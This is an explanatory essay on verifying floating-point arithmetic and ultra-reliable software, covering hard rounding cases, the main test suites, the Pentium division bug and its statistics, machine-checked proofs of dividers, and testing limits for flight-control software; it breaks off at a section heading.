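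The first binary64 number above 1 is x = 1 + 2⁻⁵². Its exact square root is

1 + 2⁻⁵³ − 2⁻¹⁰⁷ + …,

where the remaining terms are much smaller. The midpoint between 1 and x is 1 + 2⁻⁵³, so the root lies just below a rounding boundary and the correct result, to nearest, is 1. If an implementation's approximation is too high by even 2⁻¹⁰⁶, it lands above the midpoint and rounds to x instead.

In *A Precision- and Range-Independent Tool for Testing Floating-Point Arithmetic I* (2001), Verdonk, Cuyt and Verschaeren construct cases like this from the same series. For small positive N, the square root of 1 + N × 2⁻⁵² is very close to a midpoint if N is odd and to a binary64 number if N is even.

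The hardest cases for square root are rare. The square of a midpoint between adjacent binary64 numbers has too many digits to be a binary64 number itself, and for squares between 1 and 4 the nearest binary64 number is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁶ away. Exactly two of the 2⁵³ binary64 numbers from 1 up to 4 are this close to the square of a midpoint: 1 + 2⁻⁵² and 4 − 2⁻⁵¹. The pattern repeats whenever the operands are multiplied by four, so a random positive operand is one of the hardest with probability 2/2⁵³. At a billion square roots a second, random testing would take 52 days on average to reach one.

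The two operands are useful because they expose errors that also affect many other operands. Suppose that, before the final rounding, a square-root routine's approximation is always too high by 2⁻⁴⁰ of the gap between neighbouring numbers. The routine then gives a wrong answer for about one operand in a trillion. A billion random tests would have a 0.1% chance of finding the error, whereas a single test of x would reveal it. Verdonk and colleagues, following the numerical analyst William Kahan, conclude that random testing has practically no chance of exposing such an error.

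### How the main suites choose their cases

Kahan wrote Paranoia, one of the first test programs for floating-point arithmetic. It checks general properties, such as whether a larger operand can ever have a smaller square root and whether multiplication gives the same product in either order. These checks don't require correct results to compare against, but an implementation can have all these properties and still round some sums wrongly.

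UCBTEST, a later collection that includes Paranoia, has programs that use Kahan's number-theoretic methods to generate difficult products, quotients and square roots, whose exact values lie at or near the midpoint between two representable numbers. It also contains fixed test vectors, each of which lists an operation, its operands, the rounding rule, the correct result and the status flags that the operation should raise.

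The University of Antwerp tool by Verdonk and colleagues combines the UCBTEST vectors with a suite that Jerome Coonen wrote in 1984 and that major manufacturers had used. The team then added about 5,500 new vectors, which more than doubled the set, to fewer than 11,000 for the basic operations, square root and remainder. The vectors encode numbers using the precision t as a parameter, so the same vector can test any binary format with at least 24 significant bits. For instance, "1pt" means 2ᵗ, and "4i1" means the next representable number above 4.

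Many of the new vectors concern rounding. To round a result correctly, a processor needs only the first discarded digit, called the round bit, and a sticky bit that records whether any later digit is 1. If both are 0, the result is exact. If only the sticky bit is 1, the exact value is below the midpoint between two adjacent floating-point numbers. If only the round bit is 1, it is on the midpoint, and if both are 1, it is above. Verdonk and colleagues noticed that the older suites did not test all these combinations systematically for each operation, so they constructed operands for every combination that can occur.

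Some combinations can't occur. In binary64, a quotient in the normal range never falls exactly on a midpoint between two adjacent floating-point numbers. Such a midpoint has 54 significant bits, so multiplying it by the divisor would give a dividend with at least 54, but a dividend has at most 53.

Other vectors test the ends of the range. One takes the largest finite number and adds a quarter of the gap between it and the next smaller number. Rounding up must give infinity and raise the overflow flag. The other three rounding rules in the 1985 standard must return the largest finite number and leave the flag unchanged.

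*IeeeCC754++* (Hüsken, 2017) extends the Antwerp tool to the 2008 version of the standard, adding test vectors for fused multiply-add and for functions such as sine and logarithm. It also supports many more processors and software libraries. Ordinary researchers can use it to test the arithmetic their programs actually use, including the effects of the compiler and its settings.

Berkeley TestFloat generates its test cases as it runs, mixing simple patterns with random inputs weighted to make unusual values much more common than they would be in uniform draws (Hauser, 2018, *Berkeley TestFloat Release 3e*). One of Hauser's sample cases takes a number just below 2 and adds about 0.53 of the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at that size, so the sum has to round up. Another adds two numbers so large that the sum overflows.

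TestFloat has two levels, and level 2 generates many more cases than level 1. For operations such as addition and multiplication, there may be millions. QEMU's *genCases f64* contains a copy of the binary64 generator, which combines 22 settings of sign and exponent with either a short list of 4 significand patterns or a long list of 204. The short list gives 88 operands and 7,744 ordered pairs, and the long list gives 4,488 operands and about 20 million ordered pairs, before any random operands are added. A tester can also change the random seed or let the program run indefinitely.

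Hauser calls TestFloat's tests relatively simple and expects them to find rare and subtle bugs only by chance. He says the program is not especially good at testing difficult rounding cases for division and square root, and is not designed to find errors like the one in the Pentium's divider.

IBM's FPgen starts from a list of situations to cover and looks for operands that produce them. In *FPgen*, Fournier and Asaf (2002) call such a list a coverage model. Their basic example has ten types of number: NaN, infinity, zero, subnormal and normal, each with either sign. An instruction with two operands and one result has 10³ = 1,000 combinations of types. The generator can often identify impossible combinations, such as two positive subnormal numbers adding up to infinity.

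A coverage model can also specify digits and exponents, or the intermediate result before rounding. One task in the test plan for an IBM processor tested fused multiply-add. The product and the third operand had to have the same exponent and cancel almost completely, leaving a result whose exponent was 52 lower. One factor's fraction also had to contain between one and ten ones, and the other's between one and ten zeros. Many tasks of this kind are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them quickly. FPgen therefore tries several search methods in parallel and may stop without determining whether a solution exists.

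Other developers have reused IBM's models. RISC-V ISAC's *Source code for riscv_isac.fp_dataset* includes the model that combines the basic types. But IBM's published test vectors don't help much with binary64, because they contain only 32-bit tests for binary arithmetic, according to Hackage's *fptest*.

### What a clean run says

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a suite of chosen cases. Passing all 11,000 vectors doesn't show that fewer than 3 in 11,000 ordinary additions are wrong. The true rate could be higher if a fault affects some common type of sum that the suite's designers didn't think of.

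The share of failures in a test set doesn't give the error rate for random operands either. FMLIB, a library for high-precision arithmetic, came with a statement that at most one in a thousand results would be wrongly rounded to nearest for random operands. Verdonk and colleagues found a much larger share of errors, as one would expect from a test set full of difficult cases. They also found errors in rounding towards zero. The library computed a few extra digits before applying the rounding rule, and these were sometimes too few for either rule. Its author planned to compute more in the next release.

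A larger random test would not prove that the addition is correct. If only one of the 2¹²⁸ input pairs gives a wrong sum, the chance that 10¹² uniform random pairs would include it is about 3 in 10²⁷. A suite would catch the error only if its designers happened to choose that pair.

Confidence in a suite has to come from knowing how arithmetic units work and how they fail. An adder is a circuit, not a table with 2¹²⁸ separate entries, and each of its components is used in an enormous number of sums. A broken component therefore usually gives wrong answers for a whole class of operand pairs, and a suite with one pair from each class can find the fault.

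Long carries are a simple example of a case that random tests rarely reach. A carry passes through a binary position only if exactly one of the two digits there is 1. With random digits this happens half the time, so a given run of 50 positions passes a carry through with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A tester can force a long carry by adding one unit in the last place to a number whose digits are all ones. This sum is likely to reveal a broken connection between two positions, as are many others.

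The final rounding decision is even simpler. It depends on the sign, the last digit kept, the round bit, the sticky bit and the rounding rule. With five rules, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 combinations. A suite can test all of them, although nobody can test every input to the whole operation. These 80 cases test the circuit that computes the sticky bit less thoroughly, because that bit summarises many digits.

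In *FP-RVVTS*, Ruep, Schlägl and Große (2026) generated random instruction sequences for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, and kept those that increased coverage. The resulting test set for binary32 has 5,271 cases and reaches 98.87% coverage, and the one for binary64 has 5,108 cases and reaches 99.94%. The researchers ran both sets on several simulators and on the circuit description of Ara, a vector processor that has been fabricated as a chip, and found nine bugs, five of them new.

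Several of these errors affected whole classes of operands. Ara's divider and square-root unit did not support rounding to nearest with ties away from zero, so it truncated the result. The unit also computed the sticky bit from the wrong range of digits in binary64, and sometimes failed to round up. Ara's circuit for converting integers swapped the overflow and invalid flags. This error was visible only in binary16, because every 64-bit integer is within the range of binary32 and binary64. In one of the two test sets, 266 binary32 square roots failed, so the unit would have been unlikely to pass the suite by luck.

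Another bug was much harder to trigger. One simulator sometimes failed to raise the overflow flag when it used a library called FloppyFloat. Only three failures in the two test sets revealed this, one each in multiplication, division and a fused operation. Tests generated from a different random seed might well have missed it. *Solving Constraints on the Intermediate Result of Decimal Floating-Point* explains that a coverage case counts as covered as soon as one test hits it, so the high coverage figures don't rule out such a miss.

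The argument from fault classes also depends on knowing the implementation. Fournier and Asaf consider passing the IEEE suites necessary but far from sufficient, because the suites follow the standard and do not cover the special cases that each design creates. For example, a designer may add a shortcut for operands with long runs of zeros and make a mistake that affects only those operands. Sequences of instructions are another problem, because a processor works on several instructions at once and an exception in one can disturb the next. Guralnik, Aharoni and colleagues (2011) report in *Simulation-Based Verification of Floating-Point Division* that division has an exceptionally wide range of corner cases.

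FPgen gives every solution of a constraint the same chance of selection where it can, so part of the 3/n rule can be recovered within a class. If 3,000 independent draws from a class all pass, at most 0.1% of that class fails, at 95% confidence. A tester who knows how often each class occurs in use could combine such bounds into a bound on p if the classes cover the whole input space. But a class of near-ties that contains one operand in a trillion adds almost nothing to p, even if every member fails. Such a class matters mainly for compliance, which a bound of this kind can't establish.

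### Whether dividing the inputs into classes helps

Software researchers have asked more generally whether choosing tests from each of several classes beats drawing them at random. Suppose class i contains a share wᵢ of the inputs and a fraction θᵢ of its members fail. With nᵢ random tests in each class, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ,

where Π means the product over all classes. With n random tests from the whole input space it is

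1 − (1 − Σ wᵢθᵢ)ⁿ.

If 1% of all inputs fail and we divide the input space into 100 classes of equal size, the result depends on where the failures are.

| Location of the failures | One test per class | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all classes | 63% | 63% |
| Half of each of two classes | 75% | 63% |
| All of one class | 100% | 63% |

Splitting tests evenly between classes of unequal size can make them less likely to find a failure than choosing them at random. If one class holds 1% of the inputs and the failures are a random 1% of the other class, running 50 tests on each class gives a 39% chance of finding a failure, while 100 tests chosen at random from all inputs give a 63% chance.

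*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and found that random testing may often be more cost-effective. This surprised many people because textbooks tended to treat random testing as the worst method. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) tried to reconcile the result with the intuition that dividing inputs into classes should help. It found that doing so is more valuable if the classes are narrow, are based on expected faults, and have a high chance of failure when such a fault is present.

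Floating-point suites fit that description fairly well. Near-ties and infinities are narrow classes, and a fault in the circuit that handles one of these classes often affects a large share of it. The negative results are more relevant to testers who divide the inputs by a convenient rule that has little to do with likely faults. However, Hamlet and Taylor also concluded that this kind of testing, as usually practised, gives little reason for confidence when the tests pass.

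### Reference programs and permitted differences

Even a well-chosen case is useful only if the tester knows the right answer. TestFloat compares results with SoftFloat, a software implementation of IEEE arithmetic that Hauser also wrote. To check SoftFloat, the package includes a second implementation that is simpler, slower and completely independent of it. Hauser considers it unlikely that the second would reproduce a bug in the first, so an error in either should appear as a disagreement. This works well for programming slips, but it would not help if both programs followed the same misreading of the standard.

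Independence can also disappear when people reuse code. Two of the simulators that Ruep and colleagues tested can use SoftFloat for their arithmetic. If someone checked them with TestFloat, SoftFloat would be on both sides of the comparison, and any error in it would go unnoticed. In earlier work, Ruep and colleagues had used a simulator as the oracle, which risked making its quirks the specification in practice. They now use Sail RISC-V, the architecture's official executable formal specification. Testing against it confirmed the four bugs they had already reported. One arose because a simulator followed an older version of the specification, in which the maximum and minimum operations return NaN when one operand is a NaN. The current version requires them to return the other operand.

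Testing is also harder because the standard sometimes allows more than one answer. One of Hauser's examples multiplies two binary32 numbers whose exact product, (1 − 2⁻³⁰) × 2⁻¹²⁶, is slightly below the smallest normal number, 2⁻¹²⁶, but rounds to it. A processor that checks for a tiny result before rounding should raise the underflow flag, while one that checks after rounding should not. The standard permits both, so a tester has to tell TestFloat which one to expect to keep it from reporting correct behavior as an error.

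Verdonk and colleagues distinguish three permitted ways of detecting underflow, and their tool determines which one an implementation uses and whether it does so consistently. Sun's SuperSparc processors checked for underflow after rounding in binary32 and binary64, the newer UltraSparc checked before rounding, and both passed. On an Intel Pentium, the method changed between the 80-bit format and the shorter ones, and some underflowing results were rounded twice. The double rounding did not violate the standard, because the standard's rule for such processors makes an exception for underflow. TestFloat also normally accepts any bit pattern for a NaN, since the standard leaves much of that choice to the designer.

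Finally, the tester has to find out which component caused an error. When Verdonk and colleagues tested the Pentium's 80-bit square root through the GNU compiler's library function, some invalid operands raised extra flags. The errors disappeared when they called the processor's square-root instruction directly. The chip was right, but a program that used the library function would still have received the extra flags.

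## The Pentium division error of 1994

A suite of chosen test cases works if a faulty component gives wrong answers often enough for at least one case to expose the fault. The best-known fault too rare to be caught this way was in the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. Five entries in the unit's lookup table had errors that could make a quotient wrong, but only about one in nine billion random divisions was affected.

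Intel's engineers found the error in mid-1994 and quietly corrected the design for later chips. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it independently while summing the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). He noticed inconsistent results in June 1994, shortly after he added a Pentium to his group of computers, and it took him until October to rule out other causes. Three Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one.

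Nicely told Intel and then emailed other people about the error, and within weeks the story was on CNN. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip. Intel put the cost at $475 million.

### A table of quotient digits

The hard part of long division is guessing the next digit of the quotient. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which allows negative digits so that a guess only has to be roughly right. Suppose we divide 812 by 28 in decimal and guess 3 as the first digit. This is too large, because 3 × 28 is 84, and subtracting 84 from 81 leaves −3. Ordinary long division would go back and try 2, but SRT carries on. Bringing down the final 2 turns −3 into −28, the next digit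 is −1, and the quotient is 30 − 1 = 29.

The Pentium works in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes each step as

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd),

where d is the divisor, pₖ is the current remainder and qₖ is the next digit. The first remainder, p₀, is the dividend, and both operands are scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The current digit and all later ones can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the method works only while pₖ stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3.

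Often either of two digits would keep the remainder in that range. If pₖ is 1.5 times d, for instance, both 1 and 2 work. The chip can therefore choose a digit using only approximate values of the remainder and divisor. It uses seven binary digits of the remainder and four of the divisor to select one of 2¹¹ = 2,048 table entries.

The slack doesn't cover every mistake, though. If pₖ is just below 8d/3, only the digit 2 works. If the table supplies 0 instead, the later digits can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 2/3, so the quotient stays too small. The five faulty entries held 0 where they should have held 2.

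### How the entries went missing

The Pentium stores the remainder in carry-save format, as two numbers that add up to it, so that it doesn't have to wait for carries to pass along the whole number at every step. When it looks up a digit, it adds only the leading parts of the two numbers. The parts it drops may add up to a carry, so it sometimes reads the table one cell too low. The designers therefore had to make sure that the table held a valid digit for every remainder both in its own cell and in the cell below.

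This means lowering some of the limits that separate the digits in the table. The outer edge of the region for the digit 2 must stay in place, because remainders just under 8d/3 still land there. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff (2024) describes reading the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope and finding that Intel had lowered the outer edge too, which left 16 entries empty. Eleven of these are harmless because the Pentium's divisions never reach them.

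Intel's white paper had given a different cause, a script that left out a few entries when it copied the table into the chip design. Shirriff doesn't believe this, because the gaps match a mathematical mistake. Pratt raises the same suspicion in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005, first published in 1995). Their explanation seems better, since a copying error would be unlikely to leave gaps that follow one wrong line so exactly.

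According to Shirriff, the chip has a circuit that tests this table by stepping through its addresses and condensing the outputs into a 13-bit checksum. The test is in effect exhaustive and can detect a defective transistor. It could not detect this error because its oracle, the expected checksum, came from the values Intel intended, and those values were wrong.

### Finding the fault with random tests

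Whether a division fails depends only on the significands of the two operands. Binary64 has about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of significands, and by Pratt's estimate about 2 × 10²¹ of them, or one in nine billion, give a wrong binary64 quotient. Gwennap's December 1994 article *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* reports that Intel put the error rate at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ and that more than a trillion test cases agreed with this figure. A trillion random divisions should produce about 114 errors, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

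Finding the fault takes fewer tests than measuring its rate. The table gives the chance that random divisions include at least one wrong answer, with p at one in nine billion. It also gives the time the tests would take, assuming a million divisions a second on a finished chip and 100 a second in a slow simulation of the circuit.

| Random divisions | Chance of finding the error | Finished chip | Simulation on one computer |
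|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.5% | 17 minutes | 116 days |
| 9 billion | 63% | 2.5 hours | 2.9 years |
| 27 billion | 95% | 7.5 hours | 8.6 years |
| 41 billion | 99% | 11.5 hours | 13 years |

The speed for the finished chip is realistic as long as the answers can be checked quickly. Pratt, quoted in Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, put the maximum for a 90 MHz Pentium at two million divisions a second. Anyone with a Pentium and a reliable reference could therefore have found the error overnight. But Intel needed to find it before manufacture, when simulating 27 billion divisions would have taken a hundred computers a month.

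A billion tests without an error would have given a 95% upper bound of three in a billion on p. That bound would have been correct even though the table contained errors, because the true p was about 27 times lower.

### Tests aimed at the division method

Tim Coe, who designed floating-point units at Vitesse Semiconductor, studied a list of the Pentium's division errors and worked out how the chip divides. In a newsgroup post, *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (1994), he argued from the rarity of the errors alone that the chip must hold its remainder in carry-save format, as two numbers. An error would then require long runs of ones in both, which is unlikely but possible. Using a simulation of the divider, he found much larger errors than Nicely had. The best-known example is 4195835/3145727, which is 1.33382 to five decimal places, but a faulty Pentium gives 1.33374.

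In *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, Coe and Tang (1995) proved that only certain divisors can fail. The first four digits after the binary point must form one of five patterns (0001, 0100, 0111, 1010 or 1101), and the next six must all be ones. Edelman gives a new proof and explains why failures are so rare. A division can reach a faulty cell only from the cell directly below it, and never before the ninth step. So the first eight quotient digits are always right, and the error stays below 0.00005 when both operands lie between 1 and 2.

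Only 5 in 1,024 random divisors match the pattern. Drawing test divisors only from these raises the failure rate about 205-fold, to one in 44 million. Coe narrowed the search further, to the worst divisors, which lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 (or one of these multiplied by a power of two). Gwennap reports Coe's estimate that about one in 200,000 divisions by such numbers fails. The ranges Coe lists contain about 21 in a million random divisors. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one in nine billion, which is the overall failure rate for random divisors, so these ranges must account for nearly all the failures.

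| Divisors tested | Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion | 8.6 years |
| Matching the ten-digit pattern | 1 in 44 million | 130 million | 15 days |
| Just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.7 hours |

Nobody could have listed these divisors without knowing which entries were missing, so a fairer comparison is with a test based only on the general SRT method. William Kahan wrote one, SRTEST, in early 1995. Edelman explains that it concentrates on cases at and near the boundaries in the table, where designers are most likely to make mistakes, which makes it more likely than random testing to expose a broken divider. The Pentium's faulty entries were at such a boundary. A tester in 1993 could have had the same idea, because the SRT method and its boundaries were already well known.

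Pratt points out a weakness of hand-designed tests. If engineers wrongly believe that a table entry is unreachable, they will not try to write a test that reaches it, and the whole suite will miss it. Random tests do not depend on that belief. This seems a good reason to run both kinds, although random tests would have taken a long time to find the Pentium error.

### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

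Intel and IBM disagreed about how often users would encounter the error. Intel estimated one error every 27,000 years for a typical spreadsheet user, assuming 1,000 divisions a day and that every bit pattern was equally likely in both operands. At one error per nine billion divisions, however, the interval would be about 25,000 years. IBM (1994) estimated one error every 24 days.

| | Intel | IBM | Ratio |
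|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days | about 378,000 |

The factor of 90 comes from the operating distribution, since spreadsheet users mostly divide by amounts of money and the results of simple sums. The difference 4.1 − 1.1 should be 3, but neither 4.1 nor 1.1 has an exact binary representation, and the computed result falls just below 3, where divisors can trigger the error. IBM's researchers added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $29.56 and found that about one result in 2,000 had one of the five patterns followed by 32 ones. Among uniformly random bit patterns, the rate would be one in 13 billion. For the overall error rate, IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one dividend in 100,000 would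 then produce an error.

The larger factor, 4,200, comes from the assumed rate of use. IBM supposed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating spreadsheets at nearly 4,700 divisions a second, or about 4.2 million divisions a day. Gwennap calls this reasoning "transparently fallacious". Most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, and usually only a few numbers have changed, so most of the divisions repeat earlier ones. IBM was wrong to treat these repeated divisions as independent draws, because the fault is deterministic and a division that comes out right once will come out right every time.

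Less convincingly, Gwennap also considers IBM's figure of one in 100 million likely to be an extreme upper bound on the chance of an error per division. Pratt started with a collection of ones, added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its members at random, and put the results back into the collection. In 50 million divisions he counted 12 errors, about one in four million, or 25 times IBM's rate. When he divided whole numbers up to 100 after subtracting a millionth from each, about one quotient in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

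Pratt's random arithmetic isn't typical office work either, so his rates don't show how often an average user would have encountered the error. But they do show that p for the same chip varied by a factor of more than 20 million depending on the operands. Intel's trillion test cases measured p precisely, but for a distribution of operands that hardly anyone's work follows.

Gwennap estimates that Intel had shipped four to five million faulty chips. If each performed 1,000 random divisions a day, as Intel assumed, one of them would have returned a wrong quotient every two days. Shirriff, who mostly agrees with Intel, thinks that Nicely may have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use. But the chip gives no warning when a quotient is wrong, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, so there would probably be few reports even if errors were fairly common.

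### Machine-checked proofs of dividers

Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, later gave another account of the error. He said that engineers shrank the table late in the project and had a proof that the change was safe, but that the proof was wrong and the testers trusted it instead of testing the change thoroughly. Shirriff doubts the story, partly because Colwell says the table came from the older 486 processor, which did not use a table for division. Pratt nevertheless considers hand-checked proofs worse than useless for such work, because they make a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary.

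Division suits machine-checked proof because the method repeats a single step. If every table cell holds a valid digit for all the remainders and divisors that can lead to it, then a remainder within 8d/3 of zero before a step, where d is the divisor, is still within that limit afterward. The dividend starts within the limit, so by induction every later remainder is too, and after k steps the quotient is off by at most (8/3)/4ᵏ. A checker therefore has to examine 2,048 cells instead of 2¹²⁸ pairs of operands.

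Edelman mentions a program by Bryant that checks such a table using binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent logical functions. The Pentium's five faulty entries would fail such a check. The checker must also account for which cells a division can reach. Edelman notes that no division uses five other entries near the bottom of the Pentium's table, so their values don't matter, and a checker that tested them anyway might reject a good table. Pratt thinks the designers may have misjudged which cells are reachable, so reachability should be part of the proof rather than an assumption supplied by hand.

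A divider with a correct table can still give wrong results if its adders or final rounding are wrong. After 1994, Intel, AMD and IBM did extensive research on proofs about whole floating-point units, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Some of this work used theorem provers, programs that check each step of a mathematical argument and usually need a specialist to guide them. The methods worked on complex industrial designs, but engineers could rarely reuse them on the next design.

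Other methods need less guidance. In 1996 researchers published word-level model checking, a largely automatic technique that can handle SRT dividers. For the Pentium 4, Intel combined theorem proving with symbolic trajectory evaluation, which simulates a circuit with symbols instead of specific zeros and ones, so one run covers many inputs. These methods found several bugs that might otherwise have led to another recall.

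In 2023 engineers reported proving binary64 division correct in 7.5 hours of computing, after splitting the problem into smaller parts. Running 27 billion random tests at a million a second would take the same time. Those tests would have a 95% chance of exposing a fault as common as the Pentium's, but could easily miss a rarer one. The proof covers every pair of operands and needs repeating only if the design changes. The 7.5 hours don't include the work of deciding how to split the problem, so the comparison somewhat understates the effort the proof required.

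### Simulating the rest of the chip

A proof about a divider applies only to a description of that part of the chip. In the rest of a processor, each step depends on what the chip has stored, and a block with 300 bits of storage has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Model checkers avoid listing every state where they can, but large designs are still too large for them. A whole processor is also harder to specify, because it has to handle interrupts, memory and many instructions in progress at once.

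Engineers therefore tend to prove the smaller blocks and simulate the larger design with random and directed programs. They can also combine proofs by using the result of one as an assumption in the next. This works only if the surrounding circuit meets the assumptions, which simulation of the larger design can check.

Shirriff describes two other Intel bugs that a proof about division would not have covered. In 1997 users learned that a single invalid instruction, beginning with the bytes F0 0F, could lock up a Pentium until someone restarted it. Some early 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly, but only at particular temperatures, voltages and clock frequencies. Their layout left too little electrical margin, so a proof of the multiplier's logic would not have revealed the problem. Individual chips can also have manufacturing defects, which the Pentium's table-testing circuit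 was meant to detect.

Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel also made it possible to change part of a processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that control its circuits, each time the computer starts. Intel had added the feature to help its engineers debug and test chips, but after the division error it realised that the same feature could repair some faults in processors it had already sold.

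## Flight-control software and self-driving cars

A wrong quotient in a spreadsheet usually does little harm, but a failure of an airliner's flight-control software could kill everyone on board. The most frequently quoted target in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this a reasonable requirement for a critical system. The target still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

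### Ten billion hours of testing

Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA in 1993, use a target ten times as strict: a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a tester running one copy in real time should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli think budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

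Waiting for a single failure also gives only a rough estimate. To claim with 95% confidence that the target is met, under the 3/n rule, all ten thousand copies would have to run for 342 years without failing.

The target looks just as extreme for a single input. A flight-control program reads its sensors and computes new commands about ten times a second, or 360,000 times in ten hours, so the failure probability p for one input has to be about 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The faulty Pentium's p for random divisions was about 40,000 times higher.

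### Extrapolating from faults already fixed

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the failure rate falls during testing. With a reliability growth model, engineers fit a curve to this decline and extend it, hoping to predict a failure rate too low to measure. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. The table gives the measured failure probability per input, p, for six successive versions of one program, A1, and the values from the fitted line, ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × version.

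| Version of A1 | Measured p | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

On the fitted line, each repair divides p by about 4.1, so the line reaches p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs. But the testers would have to find all 23 faults, and the last one would show up only once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, which takes 340,000 years on average at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

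These figures depend on the line holding along its whole length, which is a generous assumption. Between the third and sixth versions of A1, the measured failure probability fell by a factor of 3.4, while the line falls by a factor of 70 over the same range.

Progress often slows in this way. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system and estimated its mean time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.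 A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models ignore.

### Testing speed and rate of use

So far the tests have run at the speed of real use. Butler and Finelli also consider faster testing. Let R be the time one test takes and K the number of inputs per unit of time in real use. If the system has to keep its failure probability below P over a mission of length t, the expected testing time until the first failure is about

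D = R × K × t/P.

For the flight-control target, t/P is 10¹⁰ hours. R × K is the time for one test divided by the time between uses. It equals 1 when tests run at the same rate as uses, and 1/1,000 when they run a thousand times faster. In the table, R is always a tenth of a second, and only the rate of use, K, changes.

| Rate of use | Testing speed relative to use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|---|
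| 10 a second | 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 10 | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 600 | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 36,000 | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 864,000 | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 26 million | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli therefore accept that testers could measure even this level of reliability in a system that is seldom used and quick to test. For a system used once a month, a failure-free test long enough for 95% confidence would take about 47 days. They doubt this helps much in practice. Nobody can slow down a flight-control program's inputs, and systems with fewer inputs usually do more work on each one, so R grows as K shrinks.

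Emergency systems come closest to the case that favours testing. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor may go years without a real demand. Littlewood and Strigini report a British guideline against assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for such software. Showing 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes 30,000 tests without a failure, or three weeks at one minute per test. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a reactor later proposed for Britain was required to achieve 10⁻⁹ per demand. Showing that with the same confidence would take three billion tests, or 5,700 years on one test rig at the same rate.

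Computers have become much faster since 1993, which changes the result for simple programs. A thousand processor cores could run the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ inputs needed for the flight-control target in less than two weeks at the speed of Ashmore's control algorithm without its oracle. They would need 107 years if the oracle checked every answer.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that very large-scale simulated testing had become feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limit what can be concluded more than the number of tests does. For flight control, the simulator has to reproduce the aircraft, its sensors and the weather. Even a billion simulated flights provide little evidence about how the software handles a kind of turbulence that the simulator's designers left out. The program also remembers earlier inputs, so the natural unit for a test is a whole flight rather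 than a single input.

Another way to avoid so much testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If the versions failed independently, testers could measure each one's failure rate and calculate how often two or more would fail together. For versions that each failed on one input in 100,000, that would be about three inputs in ten billion. But experiments have found that separately written programs fail together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites one estimate that voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine, which is useful but far less than the factor of tens of thousands that independence would give.

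### How far ahead a clean run predicts

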